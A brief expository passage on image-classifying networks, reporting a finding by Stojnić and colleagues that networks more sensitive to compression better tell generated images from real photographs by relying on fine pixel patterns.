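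Even traces left by the camera can be useful to a network. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to compression were better at telling generated images from real photographs, a task that depends on fine pixel patterns and not on the object shown.
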